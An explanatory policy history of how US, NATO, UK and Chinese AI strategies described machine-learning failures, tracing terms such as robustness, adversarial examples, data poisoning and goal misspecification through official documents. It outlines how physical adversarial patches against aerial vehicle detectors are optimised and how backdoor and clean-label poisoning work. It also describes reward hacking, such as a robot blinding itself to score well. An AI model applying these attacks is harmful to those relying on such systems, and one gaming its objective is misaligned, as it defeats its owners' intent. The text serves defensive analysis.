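# How defense and national AI strategies described machine-learning failures, 2016 to 2024, and what followed

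## Which machine-learning failures are at issue, and what kinds of official documents describe them?

Between 2016 and 2024 governments published a series of strategies for artificial intelligence (AI), many of them for defence. The United States published the most, and China, the European Union, NATO and the United Kingdom published their own. The strategies borrowed several terms from machine-learning research, including robustness, adversarial examples, poisoned data and misspecified goals. Researchers use most of these terms for a specific kind of failure with its own cause and remedies. A ministry that confuses two of them may pay for a remedy that does not address its problem. Whether the strategies' wording had any such effect on later rules, tests and budgets is an open question. Answering it requires knowing what the failures are and which official documents are binding.

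### How a model is trained and used

Machine learning is a way of making software in which engineers do not write the rules by hand. They collect examples, and a program adjusts a large set of numbers, the parameters, until its answers fit the examples. Take a model that looks for vehicles in aerial photographs. Engineers cut each photograph into tiles, and people label each tile "vehicle" or "no vehicle". During training the program guesses a label for a tile, compares the guess with the human label, and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess. It repeats this millions of times. (Many aerial systems also draw a box around each vehicle. Researchers call those detectors, and they fail in the same ways.)

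In symbols, training looks for the parameters θ that make this average as small as possible:

(1/n) · Σ ℓ( f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ )

Here n is the number of examples, xᵢ is a tile, yᵢ is its label and f_θ(xᵢ) is the model's answer. The loss, ℓ, measures how bad a wrong answer is. Engineers then test the model on tiles they held back, freeze its parameters and run it on new, unlabelled photographs.

This procedure does not check whether the new photographs resemble the old ones, whether the labels are right, or whether the loss reflects what the owner wants. Testing on held-back tiles helps less than it seems to, because those tiles usually come from the same collection as the training tiles, with the same seasons and labellers.

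### Snow, and a painted patch

Suppose engineers train a model to detect vehicles using only photographs taken between May and September, and the model goes into service in January. Snow covers the roads and the car roofs, and the model misses most of the vehicles. This is distribution shift, a difference between the training data and the data the model receives in use, with no attacker involved. The failure appears in use but results from a gap in the training data, and often nobody notices it at first. *Algorithmic Robustness* (Jensen, LaMacchia and colleagues, 2023) describes learned systems that can be "confidently wrong" when the surroundings change, and so mislead the people who operate them.

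*SnowyLane* (2025) tested the effect cleanly by training lane detectors on 10,000 summer frames and then running them on snow-covered rural roads. In heavy snow, the accuracy of two detectors fell to about 0.05. In light snow, the detectors still placed the lanes well in the flat image, but their performance in three dimensions dropped by about 90 percent. Some of the remaining performance depended heavily on the setting, because these roads always have two lanes of fixed width, a pattern that a detector can learn in summer and keep predicting in winter.

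Adding winter photographs to the training data solves only part of the problem. For *Nordic Vehicle Dataset (NVD)*, Mokayed, Sozos and colleagues (2023) flew a drone over northern Sweden, mostly in snow, and marked 26,313 cars in the footage. They trained detectors on part of this footage, so the training data included snow. Average precision, a combined score for finding cars and avoiding false detections, still reached only 47.3 percent for one common detector and 45.1 percent for another. Adding artificially varied copies of the training images raised the scores to 56.0 and 50.7 percent, but a stricter version of the score, which requires tighter boxes around the cars, fell from about 30 to 24.1 percent for both. More winter data can therefore correct for the unfamiliar look of snowy scenes, but not for cars hidden by snow.

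Jensen and colleagues sort remedies by how the resulting system behaves. An invariant vehicle finder would give the same answers whatever the season. A responsive one would recognise that a scene was unfamiliar and, for instance, pass the photograph to a human analyst. An adaptive one would keep learning from the winter pictures as they came in.

Now let it be July again, with the weather of the training photographs. The owner of a truck has painted a pattern on its roof, and the model reports an empty road. The photograph is an adversarial example: an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a trained model gets it wrong. There is an attacker, who acts at the stage of use and leaves the model itself untouched. Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues (2022), in *A.I. Robustness*, a survey of the research, give the formal version. For a valid input x, the attacker looks for an input x′ within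 some maximum distance of x for which the model's output is different:

d(x, x′) ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ f(x)

The distance d can be the number of pixels that differ, the Euclidean distance between the images, or the largest change to any one pixel. The survey also describes the changes as imperceptible, but paint on a roof is visible. A patch can change a small area as strongly as the attacker likes, so a defence built for faint changes across the whole image may not work against it.

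*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) shows how an attacker would make an adversarial patch. Woo and Lee started with a detector whose parameters they knew in full. A program repeatedly adjusted a digital patch to lower the detector's highest "objectness" score, which is its confidence that an object is present. The program also penalised colours that a printer cannot reproduce and abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. Woo and Lee then printed one patch as a sheet of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres for the car's roof and another as strips 3.2 metres long for the ground around it. In simulation the strips worked best and cut the score by up to 85.51 percent. Outdoors the roof patch did better, lowering the score to roughly a fifth to a third of its normal value (a ratio of 0.197 to 0.343).

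In an earlier outdoor experiment, however, printed patches caused no errors in another type of detector (*Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, 2022). The experimenters added that patches are awkward to deploy and that plain camouflage already exists, though they did not claim that no patch could ever work. Woo and Lee's later result makes the threat hard to dismiss, but it applies to one detector and to an attacker with complete knowledge of it, which they treat as an upper bound.

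Training a model on winter photographs does not protect it against an adversarial patch. Engineers can instead train it on attacked images, compare the camera with a second sensor, or use methods that guarantee a stable answer for any change below a certain size. Attacks also differ from weather because an attacker can look for a new pattern after each repair.

### Planted images and careless labels

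Other failures enter earlier, while engineers are gathering the training examples. In data poisoning, someone plants or alters training data on purpose to change what a model learns. Suppose the engineers add pictures from the internet to their collection, and someone has uploaded several hundred aerial photographs of trucks with an orange square on the roof, all labelled "no vehicle". The finished model passes its tests because no test tile contains an orange square, but it then misses any truck that has one.

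*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), catalogues such attacks. The orange square is an example of what it calls backdoor poisoning. It also lists availability poisoning, which lowers a model's overall performance, and targeted poisoning, which causes wrong answers on chosen inputs.

The orange square and the painted patch look similar from the air, but they involve different attacks. The patch exploited the model as it was, while the square required the attacker to plant pictures in the training data months before. To defend against planted pictures, engineers can restrict who adds data, record where each image came from, and search the finished model for hidden triggers. Checking labels catches only some cases, because the catalogue also includes "clean-label" poisoning, in which the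 planted images are correctly labeled.

Most bad training data comes from ordinary labelling mistakes rather than deliberate poisoning, though both introduce errors at the same stage. A contractor paid per image tile, for example, might rush and label shipping containers as trucks or miss cars in the shade of trees. Scattered errors tend to have little effect across many examples, but the model learns a consistent error as a rule. If the same contractor labelled the test tiles, the test will count that error as a correct answer.

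The remedy for accidental errors in training data is data hygiene, which includes cleaning the data, getting second opinions on labels, recording where the data came from, and controlling access to it. Some of these measures also hinder poisoning, but they don't replace a defence against it, because a poisoner, unlike a careless labeller, is trying to evade inspection. Even flawless training data does not protect against the painted patch.

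### The wrong goal

In the last version of the example, the photographs and labels are sound and no one is attacking, but the engineers have told the program to maximise the number of vehicles it detects. If a photograph is divided into 10,000 tiles and 50 contain a vehicle, a model that flags every tile finds all 50 and gets a perfect score, even though it also raises 9,950 false alarms. This is specification failure, in which a system does what its makers told it or rewarded it to do, but not what they wanted. Official texts also use the terms "goal misspecification" and "specification gaming", and researchers often use "reward hacking".

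In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an early list of research problems about accidents, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) illustrate a wrong objective with an imaginary cleaning robot. If the robot is rewarded for an environment free of messes, it might disable its own vision so that it finds none. They point out that a wrong objective does harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". Snow pictures, clean labels and guarded databases would not prevent this, because engineers introduce the error at the design stage, when they choose ℓ or whatever else they use to score the system.

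So the remedy is to change the goal and have people compare what the system does with what its owner meant. For the vehicle finder, engineers would penalize each false alarm. Someone must then decide how many false alarms one missed vehicle is worth, which depends on how the photographs will be used, not on the data. People can see the mistake in a classifier on the first day, but it is harder to spot in a system that takes many actions in a complicated setting. Amodei and colleagues expected the problem to grow as such systems spread.

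### Reliability

Reliability is a measure of failures from any cause, not a separate type of failure. Engineers define it as the probability that a system works without failure under stated conditions, for a stated time or number of uses. For example, a developer might promise that the vehicle finder will process 99 out of 100 photographs without missing a vehicle, in daylight and with no snow on the ground. The figure means little without those conditions, so a rate measured on July flights applies only to July. It also depends on nobody choosing inputs to make the system fail, because an attacker with a working patch can cause the failure on every flight, whatever the average was before.

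Robustness, a related term, means maintaining performance when conditions change. Jensen and colleagues use it only for changes that nobody designed to do harm, while Tocchetti and colleagues also apply it to attacks. A reader who sees the word alone therefore cannot know whether the vehicle finder can cope with snow, paint, or both.

### Which documents bind whom

A binding document is one that someone must obey, such as a law, directive, manual or contract clause. Much of the machine-learning vocabulary appears in non-binding documents.

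A research plan sets out what research the government should fund. The main American plan is the *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* of the National Science and Technology Council, a White House body that coordinates science policy across agencies. It guides the agencies that fund research, but Congress decides how much they can spend. A strategy sets goals for an organisation, and the Department of Defense (DoD) issued AI strategies for itself in 2018 and 2023. Principles are shorter and more general, and DoD adopted five for the ethical use of AI. An advisory commission, such as the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress created in 2018, can only make recommendations.

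The *DoW Issuances Program* (Department of War, 2026) defines five types of document in which DoD issues its rules. "Department of War" is a secondary name for DoD under an executive order of 5 September 2025 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). A directive establishes policy and assigns responsibilities in at most 12 pages, with no procedures. An instruction sets policy within one senior official's area and may add general procedures, while a manual contains the detailed procedures. Urgent matters can go into a directive-type memorandum, which lapses after two years unless extended. An administrative instruction covers the running of headquarters offices and agencies.

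All of these documents bind the department's own components, such as the armed services, the combatant commands and the defence agencies. The firm that builds the vehicle finder is not a component, but a manual's requirements apply to it when a contracting officer writes them into the contract. To direct the public or other government agencies, the Department of War must use the Code of Federal Regulations, the published body of federal rules.

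Strategies are not among the five types, but the Secretary can also set policy by signed memorandum, outside the usual process, as Secretary Mark Esper did when he adopted the AI principles in 2020. A title such as "strategy" or "principles" does not show whether a text binds anyone inside the department, so a reader has to look for a signed order behind it.

Binding texts also change. The best-known American example is Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, which the Department of Defense first issued in 2012 (*DoDD 3000.09*) and replaced in 2023 (*Autonomy in Weapon Systems*). On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered another update in National Security Presidential Memorandum 11. A week later Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the Secretary with concerns about a rapid revision, including one that "compresses test, evaluation, verification, and validation" (TEVV), the government's term for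 all checking of a system. The update was due in early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. It was still pending in late July, when Tan (2026) was arguing about how far it should go in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

A statute binds those it names. The yearly US defense authorization acts mostly direct the Defense Department, whereas the European Union's AI Act imposes duties on companies and exempts military systems. Standards are voluntary until a law or contract makes them compulsory. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* is voluntary, and Vassilev and colleagues state that their catalogue of attacks (first published as Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2024, *Adversarial Machine Learning*) does not have the force of law.

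Auditors examine what an organisation did and recommend changes. DoD's Inspector General, who audited the department's protection of AI data and technology in 2020, cannot rewrite a directive. But the department must ask the office to comment on every draft issuance, so that the final version addresses earlier findings.

Strategy documents take somewhat different forms abroad. China's State Council instructed ministries and provincial governments to carry out its AI development plan, which is not a statute. NATO's strategy is an agreement among member governments, which keep control of their own forces. The British Ministry of Defence wrote its strategy for itself and its suppliers, who owe the ministry only what their contracts require.

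### Main documents, 2012 to 2026

| Date | Document | Issuer or authors | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | Directive 3000.09 | Department of Defense | Directive |
| October 2016 | *National AI R&D Strategic Plan* (revised 2019, 2023) | US National Science and Technology Council | Research plan |
| July 2017 | *New Generation AI Development Plan* | State Council of China | National plan |
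| February 2019 | Public summary of the 2018 DoD AI strategy | DoD | Strategy |
| February 2020 | Ethical principles for AI | DoD | Principles, adopted by memorandum |
| June 2020 | Audit of AI data and technology | DoD Inspector General | Audit |
| March 2021 | Final report | NSCAI | Advisory report |
| October 2021 | AI strategy (revised 2024) | NATO | Strategy |
| June 2022 | *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* | UK Ministry of Defence | Strategy |
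| January 2023 | Directive 3000.09, new version | Department of Defense | Directive |
| January 2023 | *AI Risk Management Framework* | NIST | Voluntary framework |
| November 2023 | *Data, Analytics, and AI Adoption Strategy* | DoD | Strategy |
| 2024 | *Adversarial Machine Learning*, first edition | Vassilev and colleagues | Voluntary guidance |
| June 2024 | AI Act | European Union | Statute |
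| March 2025 | *Adversarial Machine Learning*, new edition | Vassilev and colleagues | Voluntary guidance |
| January 2026 | Instruction 5025.01 | Department of War | Instruction |
| June 2026 | National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 | US President | Presidential order |

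## How did researchers' terms reach the people who wrote the strategies?

Footnotes are the best evidence of where officials found their terms. Two American documents have enough footnotes to trace those sources: the national research plan of October 2016 and the March 2021 final report of the NSCAI, the congressional commission on AI and national security. The plan's drafters credited their list of problems to a defense presentation, and the editors of the next edition reprinted the list almost word for word. The commission worked from a list that Microsoft engineers and Harvard researchers had compiled. A long paper by the commission's ethics group includes much of that list's detail, far more than the commission's chapter summaries do.

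### Four causes of trouble

NITRD's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* appeared in October 2016. NITRD is the programme through which federal agencies coordinate their computing research, and it prepared the plan for the National Science and Technology Council. Strategy 4, on safety and security, begins with four reasons why AI systems are hard to make safe:

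- **Complex and uncertain environments.** A system can meet more situations than anyone can test, including some that its designers never considered.
- **Emergent behavior.** A system that goes on learning after deployment may come to act in ways that are hard to predict.
- **Goal misspecification.** Human goals are difficult to translate into computer instructions, so the programmed goals may differ from the intended ones.
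- **Human-machine interactions.** People respond to a system in different ways, and the variation can affect safety.

Goal misspecification describes the failure of the vehicle finder whose engineers told it to maximise detections. The other three entries match researchers' terms less closely. Snow might count as a condition that nobody considered, but distribution shift is a narrower idea, since engineers can foresee winter and still have no winter photographs. "Emergent behavior" does not apply to the vehicle finder, because its engineers freeze its parameters before it goes into service. The list suits robots that move about and learn during use better than it suits image classifiers.

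That is not surprising, because the list's source predates *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Amodei and colleagues (June 2016), by more than a year. A footnote credits the list to J. Bornstein, who presented the Department of Defense's "autonomy roadmap" at a National Defense Industrial Association conference in March 2015. Just below the list, the plan's drafters called for more investment in AI safety and, in a separate footnote, cited the paper as one of several examples of the literature. The others include an article by the computer scientists Thomas Dietterich and Eric Horvitz (2015).

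The footnotes do not show that officials learned about misspecified goals from *Concrete Problems*, or that the phrase came from the defence side. The credit to Bornstein is attached to the sentence that introduces the four causes, so it does not show who chose the wording of each one. The drafters did know the research literature. In Strategy 3, on ethics, they quoted *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute had published with an open letter.

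The drafters also distinguished robustness from security, terms that later texts used loosely. They wrote that AI in critical systems must be "robust in order to handle accidents" and should also be secure against deliberate attack. In this usage, snow is a robustness problem and the painted truck roof is a security problem. They used the researchers' term, adversarial machine learning, for attacks specific to AI and mentioned three kinds: contaminating the training data, modifying the algorithm, and making subtle changes to an object so that a system fails to identify it.

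The plan also kept the distinction between verification, which establishes that a system meets its formal specification, and validation, which establishes that it meets the user's operational needs. The difference matters when a system is given the wrong goal. A vehicle finder that flags all 10,000 tiles would pass verification if its specification were "find as many vehicles as possible", but it would fail validation because an analyst would have to look through 9,950 false alarms.

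The drafters addressed data quality in other parts of the plan. In Strategy 1 they called for better ways to clean data and find inconsistencies, and in Strategy 5 for well-documented datasets. They treated poor data mainly as an obstacle to good research and performance, and left it off the list of safety problems.

### A new opening over the old text

In September 2018 NITRD asked the public how it should update the 2016 plan, which gave researchers a formal way to influence the wording. AAAI (2018), the largest society of AI researchers, commented on each strategy. MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the government, called the 2016 text "technically accurate". The update came out in June 2019. According to NSCAI's *Trends in Responses to the RFI* (2020), a note from the commission's files, most of it was still the 2016 plan, and the main addition was an eighth strategy, on partnerships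 with the private sector.

In Strategy 4, the editors reprinted the four causes, the credit to Bornstein and the sentence that separates accidents from attacks. They reviewed the passage, since they corrected an author's garbled name in a footnote, but they didn't change the definitions. NSTC's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023) again included text from both earlier plans. This copying kept "goal misspecification" in print for years, but it is weak evidence that anyone in government was working on the problem.

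The 2019 editors placed a new opening, titled "Creating robust and trustworthy AI systems", above the old text. They wrote that growing knowledge of the field since 2016 had revealed new problems, namely ways of making a system "do the wrong thing, learn the wrong thing, or reveal the wrong thing". They gave one example of each: adversarial examples, data poisoning and model inversion, in which an attacker recovers private training data by sending a model well-chosen queries. All three examples need an attacker, but a reader could easily take "do the wrong thing" to cover every failure, because in ordinary English a system also does the wrong thing when it misses cars in the snow or pursues a badly chosen goal.

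The word "robust" also changed meaning. In the new opening, the editors asked for algorithms with provable robustness guarantees "against classes of adversaries". In the reprinted text two pages later, systems still had to be robust against accidents and secure against attacks. An agency official could have quoted the chapter to support research on either accidents or attacks.

The new text is also less exact than the old about goals. The editors explained that showing a system meets its specifications means showing that it "does exactly what it is supposed to do and no more". That is true only if the specification is right, and the definitions of verification and validation, reprinted below, allow for the case where it is wrong. The one exception is a remark in the opening that the goals of human designers should define what counts as a safe objective.

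The editors had a reason to give attacks so much space. They described rapid growth in knowledge about AI safety and security since 2016, and much of the new research was about attacks. Their sidebar on new work at federal agencies lists three research programmes on attacks, alongside safety guidance for automated vehicles.

### A list for engineers and lawyers

In *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (2019), Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues tried to list attacks and accidents together. Two of them worked at Microsoft and three at Harvard. Researchers had published more than 200 papers on attacks against machine learning in the previous two years, too many even for specialists to follow. The group wanted a "common vernacular" for software developers, security incident responders, lawyers and policymakers.

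They had drafted a first version the year before and tried it out on security and machine-learning teams at Microsoft, 23 outside partners, a standards organisation and several governments. When they described a machine-learning failure, developers and lawyers frequently thought of a familiar software attack instead, such as data theft, so the group set out to stress the differences. They do not report how many people made this mistake or exactly what they asked, so this is an impression from a consultation rather than a measurement. It is still unusually direct evidence of how people outside the field understand these terms.

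The confusion has practical consequences. Better access controls may keep out a data thief, who has to get into a computer, but they don't stop someone who can attack by painting a pattern on a truck roof, without getting into any computer. By the group's own count, the attacker violates no technical rule of access in seven of the eleven attacks on its list.

The eleven attacks, which they called intentional failures, fall roughly into four families. Attacks in the first family alter the model's input, either in the digital file or in the physical world. Those in the second contaminate its training data. In one experiment, malicious records making up 8 percent of a medical dataset changed the recommended dose of a blood thinner by about 75 percent for half of the patients. The third family extracts something valuable, such as private training data or a working copy of the model, and the fourth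 exploits a supplier, a borrowed model or ordinary software. One attack, in which the attacker makes a model perform a task its owner never intended, fits none of these families.

The list of unintentional failures has six entries:

- **Reward hacking.** This is specification failure in a system that learns from rewards.
- **Side effects.** A robot that earns its reward only for moving a box knocks over a vase on the way. The example comes from *Concrete Problems*.
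- **Distributional shifts.** Two programs learned to avoid lava in a simulated world, then failed when experimenters moved the lava slightly.
- **Natural adversarial examples.** Some unaltered inputs happen to fool a model, and testers can find them by searching for hard cases.
- **Common corruption.** Fog, noise or a tilted image lowers performance.
- **Incomplete testing.** Testers leave out realistic conditions, such as a stop sign that the wind has knocked down.

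Sorting failures by intent was useful for lawyers, who usually need to know whether anyone is to blame. It is less useful for choosing a remedy, because it counts both failures caused by snow and failures caused by wrong goals as unintentional. The list also leaves out careless labeling. The group defines an unintentional failure as one in which the system produces "a formally correct but completely unsafe outcome". This fits the vehicle finder that flags every tile, since that model does exactly what its score rewards, but it hardly fits a model that overlooks a snow-covered car, because missing the car is wrong by any standard.

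The list also took its form from computer security. For each attack, the group recorded how much the attacker must know about the model and whether the attack harms confidentiality, integrity or availability, the three properties that security engineers traditionally protect. For all six accidents, it entered "Safety of the system". The detailed table lists reward hacking and side effects under the heading "Attack Class". The group offered engineers a threat model and a scale for rating vulnerabilities, both designed with attackers in mind, and Microsoft changed its development process to include them. A team worried about the goal it had chosen for its system would have found the problem named but little help in dealing with it.

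### What the commission's ethics group kept

Eight months later, NSCAI (2020) published a first version of the "Key Considerations" as an appendix to its second set of quarterly recommendations. The final report has an abridged version, according to the contents list in NSCAI's *Appendices and Blueprints*. The long version, *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, Young and colleagues, 2021), appeared separately under the names of four people who had worked on it and was addressed mainly to national security agencies.

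They cited the Microsoft and Harvard list and adopted its division into intentional and unintentional failures. Of the intentional failures, they named data poisoning, model inversion and supply chain attacks, and referred readers to the original for all eleven. Of the six unintentional failures, they named reward hacking, side effects, distributional shifts and natural adversarial examples. They listed a fifth, inadequate testing, among the faults of ordinary software, and later recommended testing against a thorough list of realistic conditions. They seem to have reduced the sixth, failure caused by conditions such as fog and noise, to a general remark that testers can vary their test data in realistic ways.

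Horvitz and colleagues also added two kinds of accident. One arises when several AI systems, each developed and tested alone, interact in unexpected ways. The other arises when a system's objectives specify values inadequately. They compared this second kind to the fable of the Sorcerer's Apprentice, in which an enchanted broom keeps fetching water until the house floods. Their footnote cites the 2015 article by Dietterich and Horvitz, which the 2016 plan had also cited, so both official texts rest partly on the same short article for what they say about wrong goals.

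The Key Considerations discusses goals in much more detail than a fable would. Designers of a predictive maintenance system for aircraft, for example, want few false alarms, few missed faults and few extra instruments on the plane, but improving one of these may worsen another, so somebody has to decide how much each matters. Horvitz and colleagues asked agencies to record who made such choices and why, have experts review the choices, and set firm limits to rule out outcomes that a system must never produce. They compared these limits to existing military practice in system safety, so ideas were again moving from defence into AI as well as the other way.

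This advice answers the question the vehicle finder's engineers faced about how many false alarms to accept to avoid missing one vehicle, but it appears in a section on democratic values and the rule of law. The list of failures comes later, under engineering practices. An engineer who read only that section would find one sentence on badly specified values and a reference back to the earlier section.

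Elsewhere, the borrowed words became broader. Horvitz and colleagues used "robustness" to mean resilience in real-world settings, including under attack. The meaning of "emergent" also changed. The 2016 plan used it to describe systems that keep learning after deployment, while the Key Considerations used it for behaviour that comes from interactions between parts of a larger system, even if none of them learns anything new.

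Horvitz and colleagues' advice on red teams, which attack a system with its owner's consent to find weaknesses, is the clearest case of accidents being treated as security problems. They recommended red teaming for both attacks and accidents. For attacks, the teams should attack persistently and creatively, and try to make a system break its rules. For accidents, they proposed testing under realistic conditions, considering how a security vulnerability in a bought-in component could affect the whole system, and keeping an inventory of such components in case new vulnerabilities come to light. The last two are sensible precautions against attackers, but none of the three would have a red team ask whether the system's goal was the right one. The footnote refers to Microsoft's rules for secure software, so this may just be a careless transfer from another checklist. Either way, it resembles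 the confusion that Siva Kumar and colleagues had noticed among developers and lawyers.

### Threats in one chapter, confidence in another

The commissioners divided the subject between two chapters of the final report. The summary of chapter 1, NSCAI's *Emerging Threats in the AI Era*, lists "Adversarial AI" as one of five threats, alongside propaganda, the harvesting of personal data, faster cyber attacks and engineered diseases. This threat includes evasion (attacks with adversarial examples), data poisoning, the copying of models and the use of ordinary software flaws. The commissioners described it as "related to, but distinct from" traditional cyber activity.

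NSCAI made two recommendations about attacks on AI systems. Agencies should develop a framework for classifying attacks on their systems, and the government should create dedicated red teams. A footnote gives a joint project of MITRE and Microsoft as an example of such a framework. The second recommendation closely follows the Key Considerations, including the "offensive posture" that a red team should adopt, but repeats only the half on attacks. This was a natural choice for a chapter about enemies, and NSCAI had already framed the subject that way in a January 2021 draft, which opens with adversaries who will manipulate AI systems.

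Most of the discussion of accidents is in chapter 7. Its summary, NSCAI's *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, briefly lists several problems under the heading "Robust and Reliable AI". Systems make false positive and false negative errors, are "brittle" at the edges of their competence, are open to attack, and can show unwanted bias. The first recommendation is more federal research on "AI security and robustness". Brittleness here presumably includes distribution shift. A note gives one remedy for it, which is to test a system again when someone uses it in a different setting.

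Neither summary has a specific term for reward hacking or misspecified goals. The closest phrase is the hope that systems will "perform as intended", which would cover a wrong goal if a tester thought of it. The summaries omit details that may appear in the chapters or the separate "Blueprints for Action" that accompany them, but they show which distinctions the commission presented to readers with little time.

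The two chapters also define "assurance" differently. A note in chapter 1 defines AI assurance as the science of defending AI against attacks. In chapter 7 the commissioners used the definition from an international engineering standard, which is grounds for justified confidence in a system, whether or not the danger is an attack. An official who relied on this report when asking a contractor for "AI assurance" might receive either a red-team exercise or a complete test programme.

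The table compares the research plan, the Microsoft and Harvard list, and the commission's work. The Key Considerations and the chapter summaries have separate columns.

| Failure | NITRD, 2016 | Siva Kumar and colleagues, 2019 | Horvitz and colleagues, 2021 | NSCAI, summaries of chapters 1 and 7, 2021 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | Subtle changes to an object | Perturbation; physical adversarial examples | Sensor spoofing; reference to the full list | Evasion | Kept |
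| Data poisoning | Contaminated training data | Poisoning; backdoors | Data poisoning | Data poisoning | Kept |
| Distribution shift | Conditions that designers never considered | Distributional shifts; common corruption; incomplete testing | Distributional shifts; realistic testing | Brittleness | Merged with other weaknesses |
| Specification failure | Goal misspecification | Reward hacking; side effects | Reward hacking; side effects; badly specified values | No separate name | Kept in the long text, lost from the summaries |
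| Careless data work | In other strategies | Not on the list | Records of the data's origin and labels | Records of the data, in a note | A matter of paperwork |
| Trouble between people and machines | One of the four causes | Not on the list | A section of its own | A heading of its own | Kept |

### People who worked on both sides

Researchers' terms could reach officials directly because some people belonged to both groups. Eric Horvitz is the clearest example. In June 2016, four months before the research plan came out, Horvitz spoke about AI safety at a workshop held by the White House science office and Carnegie Mellon University. By the time of the final report, Horvitz was Microsoft's chief scientist, as VentureBeat reported in *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*, and chaired the commission's work on ethics. Siva Kumar and colleagues thanked members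 of the security group of AETHER, a Microsoft committee on AI and ethics that Horvitz had helped to found.

As director of IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, Jason Matheny co-led the work on the 2016 plan, and he later served with Horvitz in the commission's ethics group. The Key Considerations refer agencies to the questions IARPA asked about the risks of new technology. Siva Kumar, who did not sit on the commission, was lead author on the industry survey that the commissioners quoted in chapter 1.

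People who knew the research well were present at most stages, so it is unlikely that the terms lost precision simply because officials did not understand them. But these connections do not show who wrote or shortened any particular sentence. They also mean that the two sets of documents are not fully independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence of expert opinion than it seems.

### Why the terms became broader

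Lack of space, the simplest explanation, can account for failures being left out, but not for why evasion, poisoning and model copying kept their own names while the snow example became "brittleness" and wrong goals lost their name altogether. The long version of the Key Considerations separates reward hacking from distribution shift, while the summary of chapter 7 covers all technical failures in a few lines. But the commission had room for more detail, since its final report ran to 756 pages by VentureBeat's count. The 2019 plan also lengthened Strategy 4 but gave examples only of attacks.

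Perhaps broad words helped people to agree. The sociologist Susan Leigh Star and the philosopher of science James Griesemer (1989) studied a natural history museum in California where scientists, amateur collectors, trappers and administrators worked together although they wanted different things. They were helped by what Star and Griesemer called boundary objects, such as specimens and maps, which each group could use in its own way and all could still recognise as the same thing. "Robust" could serve a government in the same way. An engineer thinks of bad weather, a security officer thinks of attackers, and both support the same budget line. *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (Krafft, Young and colleagues, 2020) found a comparable split over "AI" itself. Researchers preferred to define it by what systems technically do, while policymakers compared systems with human thought and behaviour.

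The commission had reasons to look for common ground. Its 15 members included executives from Oracle, Amazon and Google as well as Horvitz and Matheny, and all of them approved the final report. The summary of chapter 7 begins with an argument that any of them could support, that leaders will not adopt AI, and Congress will not fund it, if it routinely fails. The need for agreement may have led the commission to use vaguer terms, but the evidence for this is thin. The ethics group included a company scientist, a former head of an intelligence research agency, a former telecommunications regulator and a university president, but the long text that came from its work still names reward hacking. A draft in which a vague term replaced a precise one after someone objected would be much better evidence than the mix of members.

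*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) is harsher about vague language. It argues that AI technologists practise "safety revisionism", replacing established safety methods and terms with ill-defined ones, which speeds up the military's adoption of AI and lowers the standard of safety it must meet. The argument is about foundation models, the large general-purpose models that became prominent after most of these texts, and it fits the earlier record poorly. In that record, the technologists supplied the more precise list, and the vaguer wording is in the summaries for general readers. The paper's warning about thresholds is still sound, because if a strategy calls for "robust" systems without naming a condition, no test result can show that a system has fallen short.

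The habits of cybersecurity best explain which terms survived. Only failures involving an attacker kept their names at every stage. Siva Kumar and colleagues saw developers and lawyers reinterpret unfamiliar failures as familiar attacks, and their own table lists accidents in a column for attacks. Horvitz and colleagues, writing about accidents, soon moved on to software vulnerabilities. Governments also already had people and procedures for dealing with attackers, such as red teams and threat frameworks, but nothing comparable existed for badly chosen goals.

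Another possible explanation, which the documents cannot rule out, is that research on attacks was growing quickly and officials wrote about what researchers were publishing. That would explain the new opening of 2019. It does less to explain the advice on accidents in the Key Considerations, whose writers had a list of non-adversarial failures in front of them. Both influences were probably at work. The commissioners, after all, stated that attacks on AI were distinct from ordinary cyber attacks, and then recommended the measures that cybersecurity already used. Those measures suit cases like the painted truck roof. They would catch a wrong goal only if someone told the red team to question the goal, and neither chapter summary includes such an instruction.

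## When a strategy says "robust", robust against what?

In February 2019 the Department of Defense published a summary of its 2018 AI strategy. In a chapter on ethics and safety, the department promised research and development for "resilient, robust, reliable, and secure AI". The summary does not define these four adjectives. A short paragraph below them lists the research goals and mixes failures that have different causes. The 2016 research plan, by contrast, had kept accidents and attacks separate.

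### One heading, several promises

The department wanted AI systems with "a lower risk of accidents". The phrase doesn't specify what would cause the accidents. The model that looks for vehicles in aerial photographs could cause one because of snow, careless labels or a badly chosen goal. A research manager could meet the department's aim by working on any one of these.

The department also called for systems to be more resilient, "including to hacking and adversarial spoofing". Hacking usually means breaking into a computer, while spoofing means deceiving a sensor or the model behind it, as the painted truck roof does. The word "including" means the goal could cover other problems, perhaps weather, but the department did not name any.

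Whether a failure counts as "unexpected behavior" depends on what the observer knows. An analyst may be surprised when the model misses cars under snow, but an engineer who knows that all the training photographs were taken in summer will not be. "Bias" is also ambiguous, since it can mean unfair treatment of people or a systematic error, and a collection of summer photographs is biased in the second sense. The snow problem could therefore come under three of the four aims.

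The department also promised to consider "emergent effects", which it explained as those that arise when two or more systems interact. Horvitz and colleagues later used "emergent" in a similar sense in their work for the NSCAI.

The paragraph ends with new methods of testing and with more defensive cybersecurity, "as a precondition for secure uses of AI". "Precondition" is the right word, because work on the model itself is wasted if an intruder can swap the photographs or replace the model. But cybersecurity can't stop someone from painting an object to fool the model, which is presumably why the paragraph mentions spoofing separately.

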